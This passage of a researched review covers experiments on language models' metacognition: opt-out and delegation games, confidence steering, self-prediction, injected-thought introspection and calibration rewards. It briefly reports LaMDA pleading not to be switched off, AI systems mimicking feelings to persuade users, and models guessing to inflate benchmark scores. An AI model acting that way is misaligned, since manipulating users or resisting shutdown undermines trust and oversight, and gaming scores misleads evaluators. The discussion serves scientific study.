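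An interim report on the same project, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, shows how much the result depends on the measure. It repeated an earlier experiment with more models and compared each model's accuracy on the questions it kept, rather than delegated, with its accuracy on the full set. Eight of 11 models were more accurate on the questions they kept in the multiple-choice science set, but only two were in the short-answer factual set. When the report instead correlated models' decisions to delegate with whether they had earlier answered the same questions correctly, most models did better than chance on all four sets, with correlations up to 0.32. The first measure had penalised models for delegating too much or too little, and for changing right answers to wrong ones between the two tests.

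### Being told to answer differently

Ackerman's second test, the Second Chance Game, measures whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question from the first test again, with a message that its previous answer was wrong and an instruction to choose a different one. The prompt doesn't show the previous answer. To follow the instruction, the model has to work out what it would have answered and then avoid it.

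Models sometimes change an answer merely because the wording of the prompt has changed. Ackerman measured this with a neutral version, which said that the previous response had been lost in transmission. The score is

(change rate in the game − neutral change rate) / (1 − neutral change rate)

A model that changes 20% of its answers under the neutral prompt and 50% in the game scores 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

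A model could also raise its score by choosing at random, by picking implausible options or by making its choices noisier. A model choosing at random would do no better than chance on questions it had really got wrong, but nearly all the models did better. A model picking implausible options would rarely land on its original second choice, but most models landed there more often than chance. Noisier choices would spread the token probabilities more widely. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini were the only models whose results none of these strategies could explain on both sets of multiple-choice questions. The interim report gave a more sceptical interpretation, that all but one of its models might be compensating for an inability to predict themselves.

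Another strategy is harder to rule out. A model told that its answer was wrong could avoid the option that would tempt most respondents, which will usually be the one it chose earlier. The models also changed their answers more often when they had been unsure at first, whereas a subject that could recall or simulate its earlier answer should find the task easiest when that answer was clear-cut.

### Raising and lowering a model's confidence

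The results from both games are correlational, so they cannot show that confidence causes a model to decline. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tried to alter confidence directly. They began with 1,000 factual questions, each with four options, and measured the model's confidence before allowing it to decline. One measure was the probability of its answer token, corrected for calibration. The other was a verbal rating, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which the model gave after seeing its own answer.

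The researchers then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. It abstained more often on questions where its earlier token confidence was lower, and it was as likely to abstain as to answer when that confidence was about 77%. Confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect on abstention as the question's difficulty, its wording and topic, or how easily a search could find relevant text. The researchers measured difficulty by GPT-4o's own average accuracy over 20 runs with the options in different orders.

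Confidence was therefore the best predictor, but GPT-4o did not use it efficiently. On a separate set of questions, its token confidence had an AUROC2 of 0.90. If that confidence was equally informative here, and was normally distributed for both right and wrong answers, declining the 56.6% of questions with the lowest confidence would have left about 94% of the remaining answers right. The prompt may explain some of the gap because it falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option. Some abstentions may therefore reflect doubt about the options rather than about GPT-4o's own knowledge.

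For the causal test, Kumaran and colleagues used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google whose internal vectors they could change. They chose 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred it only weakly or not at all. The model had answered all 50 correctly. Subtracting the average internal vector for the second group from the average for the first gave a "high-confidence" direction v. On 500 other questions, they added a multiple of it to the model's internal vector r at a chosen layer:

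new r = r + αv

They scaled v to 3% of the typical length of r and varied α between 0.5 and 2, reversing the sign of v to lower confidence. Without this intervention, Gemma abstained on 28% of the questions. At the strongest settings, averaged over 11 layers, it abstained on 66.5% when they lowered confidence and on 7.0% when they raised it. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% between these extremes, so the intervention affected how often the model answered far more than it affected accuracy.

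It is less certain that the vector represents confidence. The two groups of questions differed in how much probability the model gave to abstaining, so the vector may partly represent a tendency to choose option 5. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the effect passed through a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers. But the model abstains exactly when option 5 has the highest probability, so that shift is nearly the same thing as the result. A vector built from trials without a fifth option would be a cleaner test, but the researchers used trials with one because they wanted the vector to come from the context in which they applied it.

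In all four models analysed, the confidence ratings helped to predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token confidence, although they were worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. A model's decision to abstain therefore depends on more than how strongly it favours one option, which counts against response competition as the only explanation.

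### What the model brings to the test

An animal has to learn from rewards what declining is worth, whereas a model can read the payoffs in the prompt. While learning the payoffs, the animal may also learn which sounds or pictures tend to end in failure. Kumaran and colleagues gave no feedback during the test, so their models could not have learned from it which questions to avoid. The models could have learned this in training, though, if a developer had rewarded them for declining certain kinds of question.

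Telling a model the payoffs does not guarantee that it will follow them. In a further experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a given threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. The model abstained more as the threshold rose. But their fitted curve implies that when the model was 80% confident, it was already abstaining half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

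Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025) kept closer to the animal procedure in *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*. They tested vision-language models and reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to earn more reward. Both had to learn to tell two stimuli apart. They were rewarded for right choices and punished for wrong ones, and could also decline to choose. A system that monitors its uncertainty should decline more often as the stimuli become more alike. The researchers report "some limited evidence" of this in a one-page conference abstract that gives no effect sizes.

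Mistakes also have different consequences for animals and models. A monkey that makes a bad bet loses pellets or has to wait, whereas a model that states 95% and is wrong loses nothing. Adding points to the prompt does not fully replace this penalty, because the points have no effect on the model after the conversation ends. They act as an instruction, so a model that declines too rarely may be following the instruction badly rather than lacking information about its own knowledge. A reward has a lasting effect on a model only during training, when it changes the parameters.

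A small change to the prompt can make a model behave very differently. The threshold instructions that worked for GPT-4o hardly affected Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instructions, 13 of which produced abstention rates above 80% when the threshold was 100%. They used the one that produced 100% abstention. This choice is reasonable for testing whether Gemma can use a threshold at all, but it does not show how Gemma would usually behave. Random sampling also adds variation. Even with little or no random sampling, models in the Delegate Game changed their earlier answers on nearly 30% of the questions they kept.

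Researchers can also rerun a model from the same starting point with one word changed, and it won't remember the previous run. A monkey, by contrast, remembers earlier trials, gets tired and fills up on pellets. If researchers report results for many prompts, they can measure how much the results vary.

A model's internal states are much easier to reach than an animal's. To disrupt a monkey's memory or its betting, researchers used magnetic pulses or interfered with a whole region of the brain. In an open model, they can record every internal value and add a chosen vector at a chosen layer. Kumaran and colleagues could partly predict both Gemma's token confidence and its confidence rating from the model's internal vector just before it answered. That vector predicted whether the answer was right only modestly better than chance (an AUROC2 of 0.59), so a model can act consistently on a signal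 that is only weakly related to its accuracy. Access to every value also does not settle what a pattern represents, as the doubts about the steering vector show.

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, recommend the methods of comparative psychology as a guard against both overstating and understating what AI systems can do. Language models need controls beyond those used for animals, because their training text contains many expressions of human doubt and may well contain published accounts of the opt-out test and similar experiments, including what a successful subject does.

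### The gaming problem

The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call the general difficulty "gaming" in a 2023 essay on sentience, the capacity to have feelings. YFile (2023), the news site of York University in Toronto, reproduces their definition. A system games the criteria for sentience if it has no feelings but uses human-generated training data to mimic behaviour likely to persuade people that it does. Their example is LaMDA, a Google chatbot that generated pleas not to be switched off. A person's report of fear is evidence of fear, but the same words from LaMDA are not, because its training text already contained discussions of what an AI would have to say to convince a user.

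A system can game a test without intending to deceive. It might also benefit from appearing sentient when it isn't, since persuading users of its sentience could serve many objectives it might have, as Andrews and Birch note in an essay passage that LSE (2023) reproduces. By contrast, Birch says in the IEEE Spectrum interview *Worry About Sentient AI*, nobody has to worry that a mouse has learned what humans find persuasive, so sentience can be the best explanation for mouse behaviour that suggests it.

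As with Yampolskiy's illusion test, the strength of the evidence depends on how likely the behaviour would be without any feelings. That probability may be small for an animal, because few other processes would produce the behaviour, but training on human text makes it large for a language model. If a model would write "I feel unsure" equally often with and without feelings, the sentence is no evidence either way. For the same reason, the gaming problem cannot show that a model has no feelings.

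Reports of self-monitoring raise the same problem as reports of feelings. A model that writes "I'm not certain" after a hard question may be checking its own state, or it may be continuing the text as a person would, so the words alone do not show that it is monitoring itself. Conclusions about calibration still hold, because users can rely on well-calibrated confidence for similar questions even if the model learned which number to give, and when, entirely by imitation.

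### Could an imitator pass an opt-out test?

Replacing words with choices does not by itself solve the problem, because human text also shows which questions people find hard. Suppose a model faces 100 questions of the following kinds (the numbers are invented):

| | Model would be right | Model would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks easy to people | 40 | 10 |
| Looks hard to people | 10 | 40 |

An imitator that declines whatever looks hard to people will accept the 50 questions in the top row and get 80% of them right. If it had to answer all 100, it would get 50% right. Researchers look for the same advantage on chosen tests when they study monkeys and rats, but the imitator gains it without self-monitoring. The correlation between its choices and its ability to answer is 0.6, higher than any Ackerman found for a real model.

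Comparing questions within a row distinguishes the two explanations. In each row, the imitator declines the questions it would get right as often as the ones it would get wrong. A system that monitors its own knowledge would mostly decline questions it would get wrong (the right-hand column), including ones that people find easy. Ackerman's controls make this kind of comparison, so an imitator that relied only on the controlled features would score about zero.

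After the controls, the models' decisions to delegate still tracked their own uncertainty, but cues to a question's difficulty often predicted those decisions as well or better. The results also depended on the form of the test. When Ackerman asked models how confident they were, their ratings generally depended more on these cues, and less on the spread of their token probabilities, than their decisions to delegate did. In another version, with no teammate, models could either pass or answer, gaining a point if they were right and losing one if they were wrong. Their choices followed estimates of how hard people would find the question more closely than in the Delegate Game. Watching a particular teammate succeed and fail in that game may make a general idea of what people find hard less useful.

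Besides how hard a question looks to people, a model could use outside information about how hard it is for other models. The same questions tend to be difficult for different models, and Kim and Moon cite work showing that this shared difficulty drives language models' confidence. A model could have learned from its training which kinds of question language models get wrong, and decline those without checking its own state. Ackerman accepts that some developers may have taught their models this, but doubts that it explains success across several companies' models and on obscure facts that nobody is likely to have trained them to recognise. Comparing each model's choices with other models' mistakes would test the explanation more directly.

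Steering does not rule out the possibility that Gemma declined questions because they looked hard either, since a vector for "looks hard" would also change how often it abstained. Kumaran and colleagues used only questions that the model had answered correctly, but this does not ensure that the two groups looked equally difficult.

A reinforcement-learning agent trained without human text cannot imitate human doubt, so the gaming problem does not apply to it. The associative explanation still applies, because reward may have taught the agent to decline certain stimuli. Researchers could test for this as they did with monkeys, by giving the agent new stimuli and a new task without further training and checking whether it still declines the trials it would get wrong.

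## Does the report come from the system's own state or from a guess about the question?

A model can state well-calibrated confidence without using any information about itself. Suppose it gets 95% of questions about capital cities right and 30% of questions about the mayors of small towns. Anyone who had seen those results could make well-calibrated forecasts by giving 95% for the next capital and 30% for the next mayor. A model that states the same numbers may only be recognising which questions are hard, like the imitator in the opt-out test. It may also be assessing the answer it has just written as it would assess an answer from any other source.

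A report shows introspective access if it depends on the model's internal state and not only on what an outsider could infer from the question. For example, a model asked to name mayors would have to distinguish the ones it can name from the ones it can't.

### Tests that separate the two

One test is to have a second model forecast the first model's success. If both have seen the same record of the first model's results and the first still forecasts better, it may be using information the second lacks. The test also has to be repeated with the roles swapped, because one model may simply be the better forecaster.

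Researchers can also train a simple predictor to estimate, from the question alone, whether the model will answer correctly. If the model's confidence predicts its mistakes no better than this predictor does, there is no reason to think the confidence draws on anything beyond the question. If it predicts them better, the extra information may still come from the text of the answer, so researchers should then show the predictor the answer as well.

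The most direct test is to change the model's internal state while keeping the question the same. A guess based only on the question would stay the same, so a report that changes with the state must depend on it. But changing the state can also alter the report directly, whether or not the model detects the change.

A self-report can be correct without coming from the system's own state. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes a test in which a model writes a sentence at a low or high temperature and then says which it was. If the sentence is garbled, anyone can tell that the temperature was high. The test therefore counts the self-report as introspection only if it is more accurate than the guesses of other models given the same prompt and sentence.

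### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared how well GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B could predict what they would do in hypothetical situations, a simpler task than judging confidence. For example, a model might have to give the second character of its own continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out the continuation or any reasoning, and the researchers then ran it on the original prompt to check its prediction.

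Without training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same examples. They then tested all the models on kinds of prompt that were not in the training examples.

| Predictor | Accuracy at predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Accuracy at predicting GPT-4o |
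|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

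The models also learned something about the probabilities of their own answers. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it predicted the second character of its answer accurately, it would say "a" 70% of the time and "e" 30%. Training Llama on its own behaviour cut its average error on such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7, while training a model on another's behaviour cut the error only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so they did not show how likely the alternatives were.

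Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%.

One proposed explanation is self-simulation, in which the model works out its continuation internally and then reads off a property of it, such as the second character. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Models also lost their advantage over other models in predicting their own behavior when the question was whether they would abandon an answer if a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted itself correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly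 76.5% of the time.

Predicting whether an answer will be right is a different problem, because it depends on the facts as well as on the model. Binder and colleagues suggest that self-simulation could still help if a model can turn the probability of its simulated answer into words. They describe the 2022 evidence on this from Kadavath and colleagues, who used much weaker models, as mixed but generally positive.

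### Replies for and against

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Song and colleagues object that a model could predict itself better than another model can without introspecting, because the two may differ in their training data or in how they learn. Running the test in both directions doesn't answer this objection, since those differences could give each model an advantage in predicting itself. A fairer test would check whether a model predicts itself better than a very similar model can. Song and colleagues studied models' knowledge of language, which people reveal when they judge whether a sentence sounds acceptable, and concluded that the models did not introspect.

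Later studies disagree, but they also test different things:

- *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) introduces a benchmark meant to separate self-modelling from outside inference, and reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others to predict that behaviour more than explanations from other model families do, even when the other models are stronger. Some of this advantage could come from a model seeing its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering, showed it too.
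- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how they would behave under altered prompts. Both improved a lot, but each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

Most tests that directly measure how well models predict correctness find that they have no advantage in predicting their own. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had five models, without extra training, predict whether each of five models would answer correctly. Models were not consistently better at predicting their own success than at predicting the others'.

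Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that such comparisons can hide a real advantage because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. In their experiments with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. If two models can both name a capital but neither can name a mayor, an internal signal that tracks whether one model can answer will also predict whether the other can.

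Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Some probes read the model's own vectors, and others read a different model's vectors for the same question. Over all questions, a model's own vectors were usually no better than the best vectors from other models. The researchers then kept only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, the model's own vectors gave better predictions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by about 5%. On mathematics questions, they still had no advantage.

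This selection could exaggerate the gap, because anything the outside probe has learned from the other model's own success now leads it to wrong predictions. But the same selection produced no gap in mathematics, so it does not always create one. It also makes sense that factual recall and mathematics would differ, because whether a fact is stored depends on the particular model, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem is largely visible in the problem.

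The same reasoning may reconcile some of the other results. A model's access to itself can help only if the question lacks some of the relevant information. The prompt "Near the summits of Mount" doesn't show whether Llama would continue with "Fuji" or "Everest", so an outsider has little basis for predicting the answer. Outsiders can mostly judge the difficulty of an exam question from the question itself, so introspection can add little. But Ashuach and colleagues used probes to read vectors, so even their positive result shows only that private information exists, not that a model uses it when it states its confidence.

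### Inserting a state and asking about it

If researchers put a known state into a model, they can check its report against what they inserted. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He told the model that he might inject "thoughts" into its activations, the internal values it computes as it processes text. On some trials he added a vector that represents a concept, such as text in all capitals, and on others he added nothing. He then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

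According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up study, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of the injected trials and almost never reported a thought when there was none. A positive report was therefore strong evidence of an injection, while a negative report was only weak evidence against one. If half the trials had an injection, the chance that a trial had one after the model answered "no" would still be 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.50), or about 44%.

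Claude sometimes reported an injected thought before it had written anything about the concept. A later report could be an inference from its own output, because an injected concept can push a model to write about that concept, and the model could then infer from the odd text that something had happened. An immediate report is harder to explain that way. Lindsey still warns that parts of the reports, such as a remark that the thought seemed "overly intense", may be embellishments prompted by the wording of the question.

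Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and examined another explanation. Injecting a vector for "ocean" raises the probability the model assigns to text about the sea, so it assigns a low probability to an ordinary prompt about injected thoughts. The model could infer from this mismatch that something is wrong, without inspecting the inserted state. Lederman and Mahowald describe the ability as content-agnostic, which suggests that the model detects a disturbance in general more than it identifies a particular thought.

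None of these trials asked a model how sure it was, and doubt is different from a concept such as "ocean". The closest equivalent for confidence is an experiment that moves a state of high or low confidence from one question to another.

### When the model works out its confidence

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) ran that experiment in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, as part of a larger study of where stated confidence comes from. A model might work out its confidence only when asked, by going back over the question and answer, or it might evaluate the answer while producing it, store the result, and retrieve it on request.

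The researchers could tell whether the model computed its confidence before or after the request for a rating, because each token's vectors in a language model can depend only on that token and earlier ones. Their prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break, and then instructions for rating confidence. The vectors at the line break cannot reflect those instructions, so if they encode the confidence, the model must have computed it before the request.

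Kumaran and colleagues took the vector at the line break after an answer that Gemma 3 27B had rated with low confidence. They put it at the line break after an answer that Gemma had rated with high confidence. Gemma's rating of the second answer fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The reverse swap raised the rating, and swaps between answers with similar ratings had much less effect. Changing the vector at the next token had no effect on the rating, so the information about confidence seems to be specifically at the line break.

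They also traced how information reached the rating by blocking attention between certain tokens. When the token just before the rating could not attend to the question or answer, only about 10% of the ratings changed, the same as in a control condition. When it could not attend to the line break, up to 21% changed with a short prompt. Most ratings still stayed the same, so the line break is probably not the only route. With a long prompt, blocking attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also passed through the words of the instructions.

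The stored signal contains more than token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the vector at the line break explained 38%. Changing the vector that produces the answer's first token had no effect on the rating. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question separately from generating it. They found similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before it answers.

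These experiments show that the stated number depends on an internal state and that the model does not calculate it from the question's difficulty at the last moment. They do not show that the state is about the model itself. Kumaran and colleagues supplied the answer in the prompt, and point out that this gives the same vectors as when the model generates the answer. The vectors would also be the same if someone else had written an identical answer there, so the model may be rating the answer regardless of who wrote it. The study did not compare Gemma's ratings with another model's ratings of the same answers, and it leaves open whether the process counts as introspection in a stronger sense.

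### Correctness and stated confidence as separate directions

A signal can be present in a model without affecting what the model says. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for two directions in the internal vectors of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families. The first was meant to predict the model's chance of answering a question correctly, estimated from 50 attempts, when the model answered without mentioning confidence. The second was meant to predict the confidence rating the model gave in a separate prompt, where it did not answer the question.

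In Qwen2.5-7B, both directions were easy to find, and values from the first correlated at 0.80 with the model's accuracy. But the two directions were nearly at right angles. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has accurate information about its chances but does not use it when stating its confidence.

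Orthogonality is weaker evidence than it may seem. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to orthogonal, so the result shows only that the two directions are unrelated, not that the model keeps them apart. Measurements along orthogonal directions can also be correlated. On a chart of height and weight, the axes are at right angles, but taller people still tend to be heavier. A model's stated confidence could therefore track its accuracy to some extent even though the two directions are orthogonal.

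The angle also depends on the prompt. Miao and Ungar calculated a second pair of directions as differences between average vectors, such as the average for high ratings minus the average for low ones. The similarity between these directions was as high as +0.26 when Qwen only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it also solved the problem in the same reply. The researchers call this reasoning contamination.

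This can be consistent with the evidence that stated confidence draws on an evaluation of the answer, because the models gave their ratings at different stages. Gemma rated an answer it could already see, and its ratings separated right from wrong answers moderately well, with an AUROC2 of 0.71. In Miao and Ungar's main comparison, smaller models rated questions they had not yet answered. A model that evaluates an answer only once the answer exists would have little to base a rating on before answering.

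Other measurements of small models show a gap between internal signals and stated confidence. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B stated close to maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC2 of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for a measure based on its first-token probabilities and up to 0.837 for a probe that read its internal vectors. Cacioli attributes the gap to the model failing to report information it has.

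A probe learns from thousands of answers that researchers have already marked as right or wrong, but the model has no such labels for its own vectors. Kumaran and colleagues could also predict whether Gemma's answers were correct from vectors in places where changing them had no effect on its confidence rating. A probe can therefore find information that the model doesn't use when it rates its confidence.

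### Circuits that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B that make them confident when they are wrong. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When a model was confident in a wrong answer, the researchers replaced that answer in the prompt with the correct one and asked for the rating again.

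Zhao and colleagues focused on cases in which the true answer lowered the model's confidence, and traced the difference to specific connections inside the model. They measured the model's preference for high numbers, such as 90, over low ones, such as 10. In Qwen, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections (0.6%) were enough to reproduce most of this preference, and removing them eliminated 75 to 79% of it. Most of the important components were in the middle and later layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions.

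The question stays fixed in this experiment, so its difficulty cannot explain why the model rates its own wrong answer above the correct one. The rating must depend on how the model responds to the particular answer, perhaps on how familiar it seems. A report can therefore draw on something specific to the model and be less accurate as a result. An outsider who knew the correct answer and ignored the model's state would have given the opposite ratings.

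Zhao and colleagues also changed the ten most important components while the models rated their answers. On one set of questions, this cut Llama's calibration error from 0.570 to as little as 0.018. But the Brier score at that setting was 0.161, worse than the 0.146 at another setting with a calibration error of 0.063. The Brier score also depends on how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, so the first setting must have separated them less well. Some of the improvement therefore seems to have come from giving most answers a similar, lower rating, which does not require better self-knowledge.

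### Measuring faithfulness

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measure how closely a model's wording matches its internal confidence. They look at each claim in a reply. The claim's decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give it after reading the reply, so "The limit is 60" is more decisive than "The limit is probably 60". Internal confidence is the share of the model's other sampled answers that do not contradict the claim. The score for a reply is

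faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

where the average runs over the claims in the reply. Suppose that seven of ten sampled answers agree that a blurred sign reads 60. If the model writes "The limit is 60" and readers take this as certain, the score is 1 − |1 − 0.7| = 0.7. If it writes "The limit is probably 60" and readers take this as 70%, the score is 1.

A model that answers mostly easy questions could score well by always sounding certain. Yona and colleagues therefore also average the scores so that every level of internal confidence counts equally, which gives a model that always sounds certain only 0.5. Liu and colleagues report that, in Yona and colleagues' study and later ones, open and commercial frontier models largely failed to express their internal uncertainty faithfully, even with specialised prompts. But telling a model in its instructions that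 it has good metacognition improved its faithfulness.

A model can score higher without its reports being based on its internal state. A model that conveyed 50% confidence in every claim would have an average gap of 0.25 across the levels and a score of 0.75, although its wording would carry no information about its state. Some of a prompt's benefit could therefore come from making the model hedge more often in general.

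### Why some consciousness researchers care

The difference between monitoring a state and guessing about a question matters for reliability and, on some theories of consciousness, for whether the state is conscious. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents that state in a suitable way. A driver who arrives home with no memory of the route must have seen the road in some sense, but supporters of these theories would say the driver was not aware of seeing it.

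Perceptual reality monitoring is a version of this idea that describes a mechanism. Activity in the visual parts of the brain can come from the world, from imagination or memory, or from random noise. According to the theory, a monitor distinguishes these sources using cues such as how strong the activity is and whether the person can change it at will. A perception becomes conscious when the monitor classifies it as a reliable representation of the world.

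Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) listed properties that would each make consciousness in an AI system more likely according to leading scientific theories. One is metacognitive monitoring that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. They assume, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness.

A model can be calibrated by recognising hard questions, so good calibration alone would not show that it has introspective confidence, a judgement of reliability that draws on the state being judged. The theory requires introspective confidence because its monitor inspects the perceptual state, at least in part.

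One proposed test of whether a model's confidence reports come from its own state is to impair the model and see whether its confidence changes to match. The model first answers a set of perceptual questions and rates its confidence in each answer. Researchers then alter its activations so that it does worse on only some of the questions, and ask all of them again. The model passes if its new ratings fit the new pattern of right and wrong answers better than the old ratings do.

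Suppose a model reads 50 white signs and 50 yellow ones, gets 90% of each right and states 90% confidence throughout. The disturbance then cuts its accuracy on yellow signs to 30%. The photographs are the same, so a forecast based on how hard they look would not change. The table shows three possible responses, with invented numbers:

| Response to the disturbance | Confidence, white signs | Confidence, yellow signs | Brier score (lower is better) |
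|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 90% | 0.33 |
| Lower confidence everywhere | 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| Lower confidence on yellow signs only | 90% | 30% | 0.15 |

The second model would pass, because its score is better than if it had kept its old ratings. But its new ratings don't show which readings became unreliable. The disturbance may have triggered a general signal that something was wrong, as in the work on injected thoughts, or it may have acted directly on the part of the model that produces the rating. A stricter test would require confidence to fall only where accuracy fell, and would use several different disturbances.

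Models may be able to notice some disturbances. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues titled *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*. Dropout sets some internal values to zero, and Gaussian noise adds random amounts to them. To pass the stricter test, a model would also have to identify which of its answers the noise had made wrong.

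Even the third response would leave several explanations open. If the model rates its answers after giving them, it could detect from the answers alone that its readings of yellow signs look strange, as an outside observer could. Asking for the rating before the answer would prevent this. Confidence could also fall because the disturbed vectors favour each possible answer less strongly. The report would then depend on the model's own state, but the model would not have the separate monitor that the theory requires to judge whether that state is reliable.

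It is also unclear what counts as perception in a language model. The proposal suggests reading comprehension as a perceptual task, but a mistake in reading a passage could come from faulty reasoning or memory. A vision-language model offers a clearer case, because researchers could disturb the vectors from its image encoder without changing the rest of the model. The small models in the fog experiment might well fail this test, since most of them still stated high confidence when the image had almost disappeared.

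Finally, the test measures reports given on request, whereas the monitor in the theory works automatically and determines which perceptions become conscious. A model could learn to rate its own reliability without having such a monitor. Passing would be evidence of consciousness only to the extent that perceptual reality monitoring is the right theory and applies to computers, neither of which depends on the model's performance.

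## Can training make the reports more accurate, and what does a trained report show?

Training can bring a model's stated confidence much closer to its accuracy, at least in the small open models that researchers have mostly used. It also makes the stated confidence harder to interpret, because a model can learn how much confidence to report for each kind of question without drawing on its own state.

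### Why models learn to guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) blame overconfident errors partly on how developers grade models. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Some errors begin in pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" instead, but most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know".

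Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first declines to answer the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40, gets four right and scores 64. A developer who wants a high score will prefer the model that guesses.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and set a matching penalty. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses

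t / (1 − t)

With this penalty, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t, by the same arithmetic as in the animals' opt-out tests. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, so the model that guesses now scores 64 − 3 × 36 = −44, while the other still scores 60. The United Nations University article *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* compares this to older versions of the SAT, an American college-admissions exam, which took off marks for wrong answers.

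*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version published in Nature, calls such tests "open rubric" evaluations. It proposes adding the rule to existing benchmarks, because separate tests for hallucination rarely make the leaderboards. Varying the penalty would also show whether a model declines to answer more often when the penalty is higher. Stating a threshold does not ensure that a model follows it (GPT-4o tended to abstain too early), so training also has to include the incentive.

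### A reward for calibrated confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, and training makes the attempts that earn a high reward more likely. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it encourages guessing just as the benchmarks do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty:

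reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p × (1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

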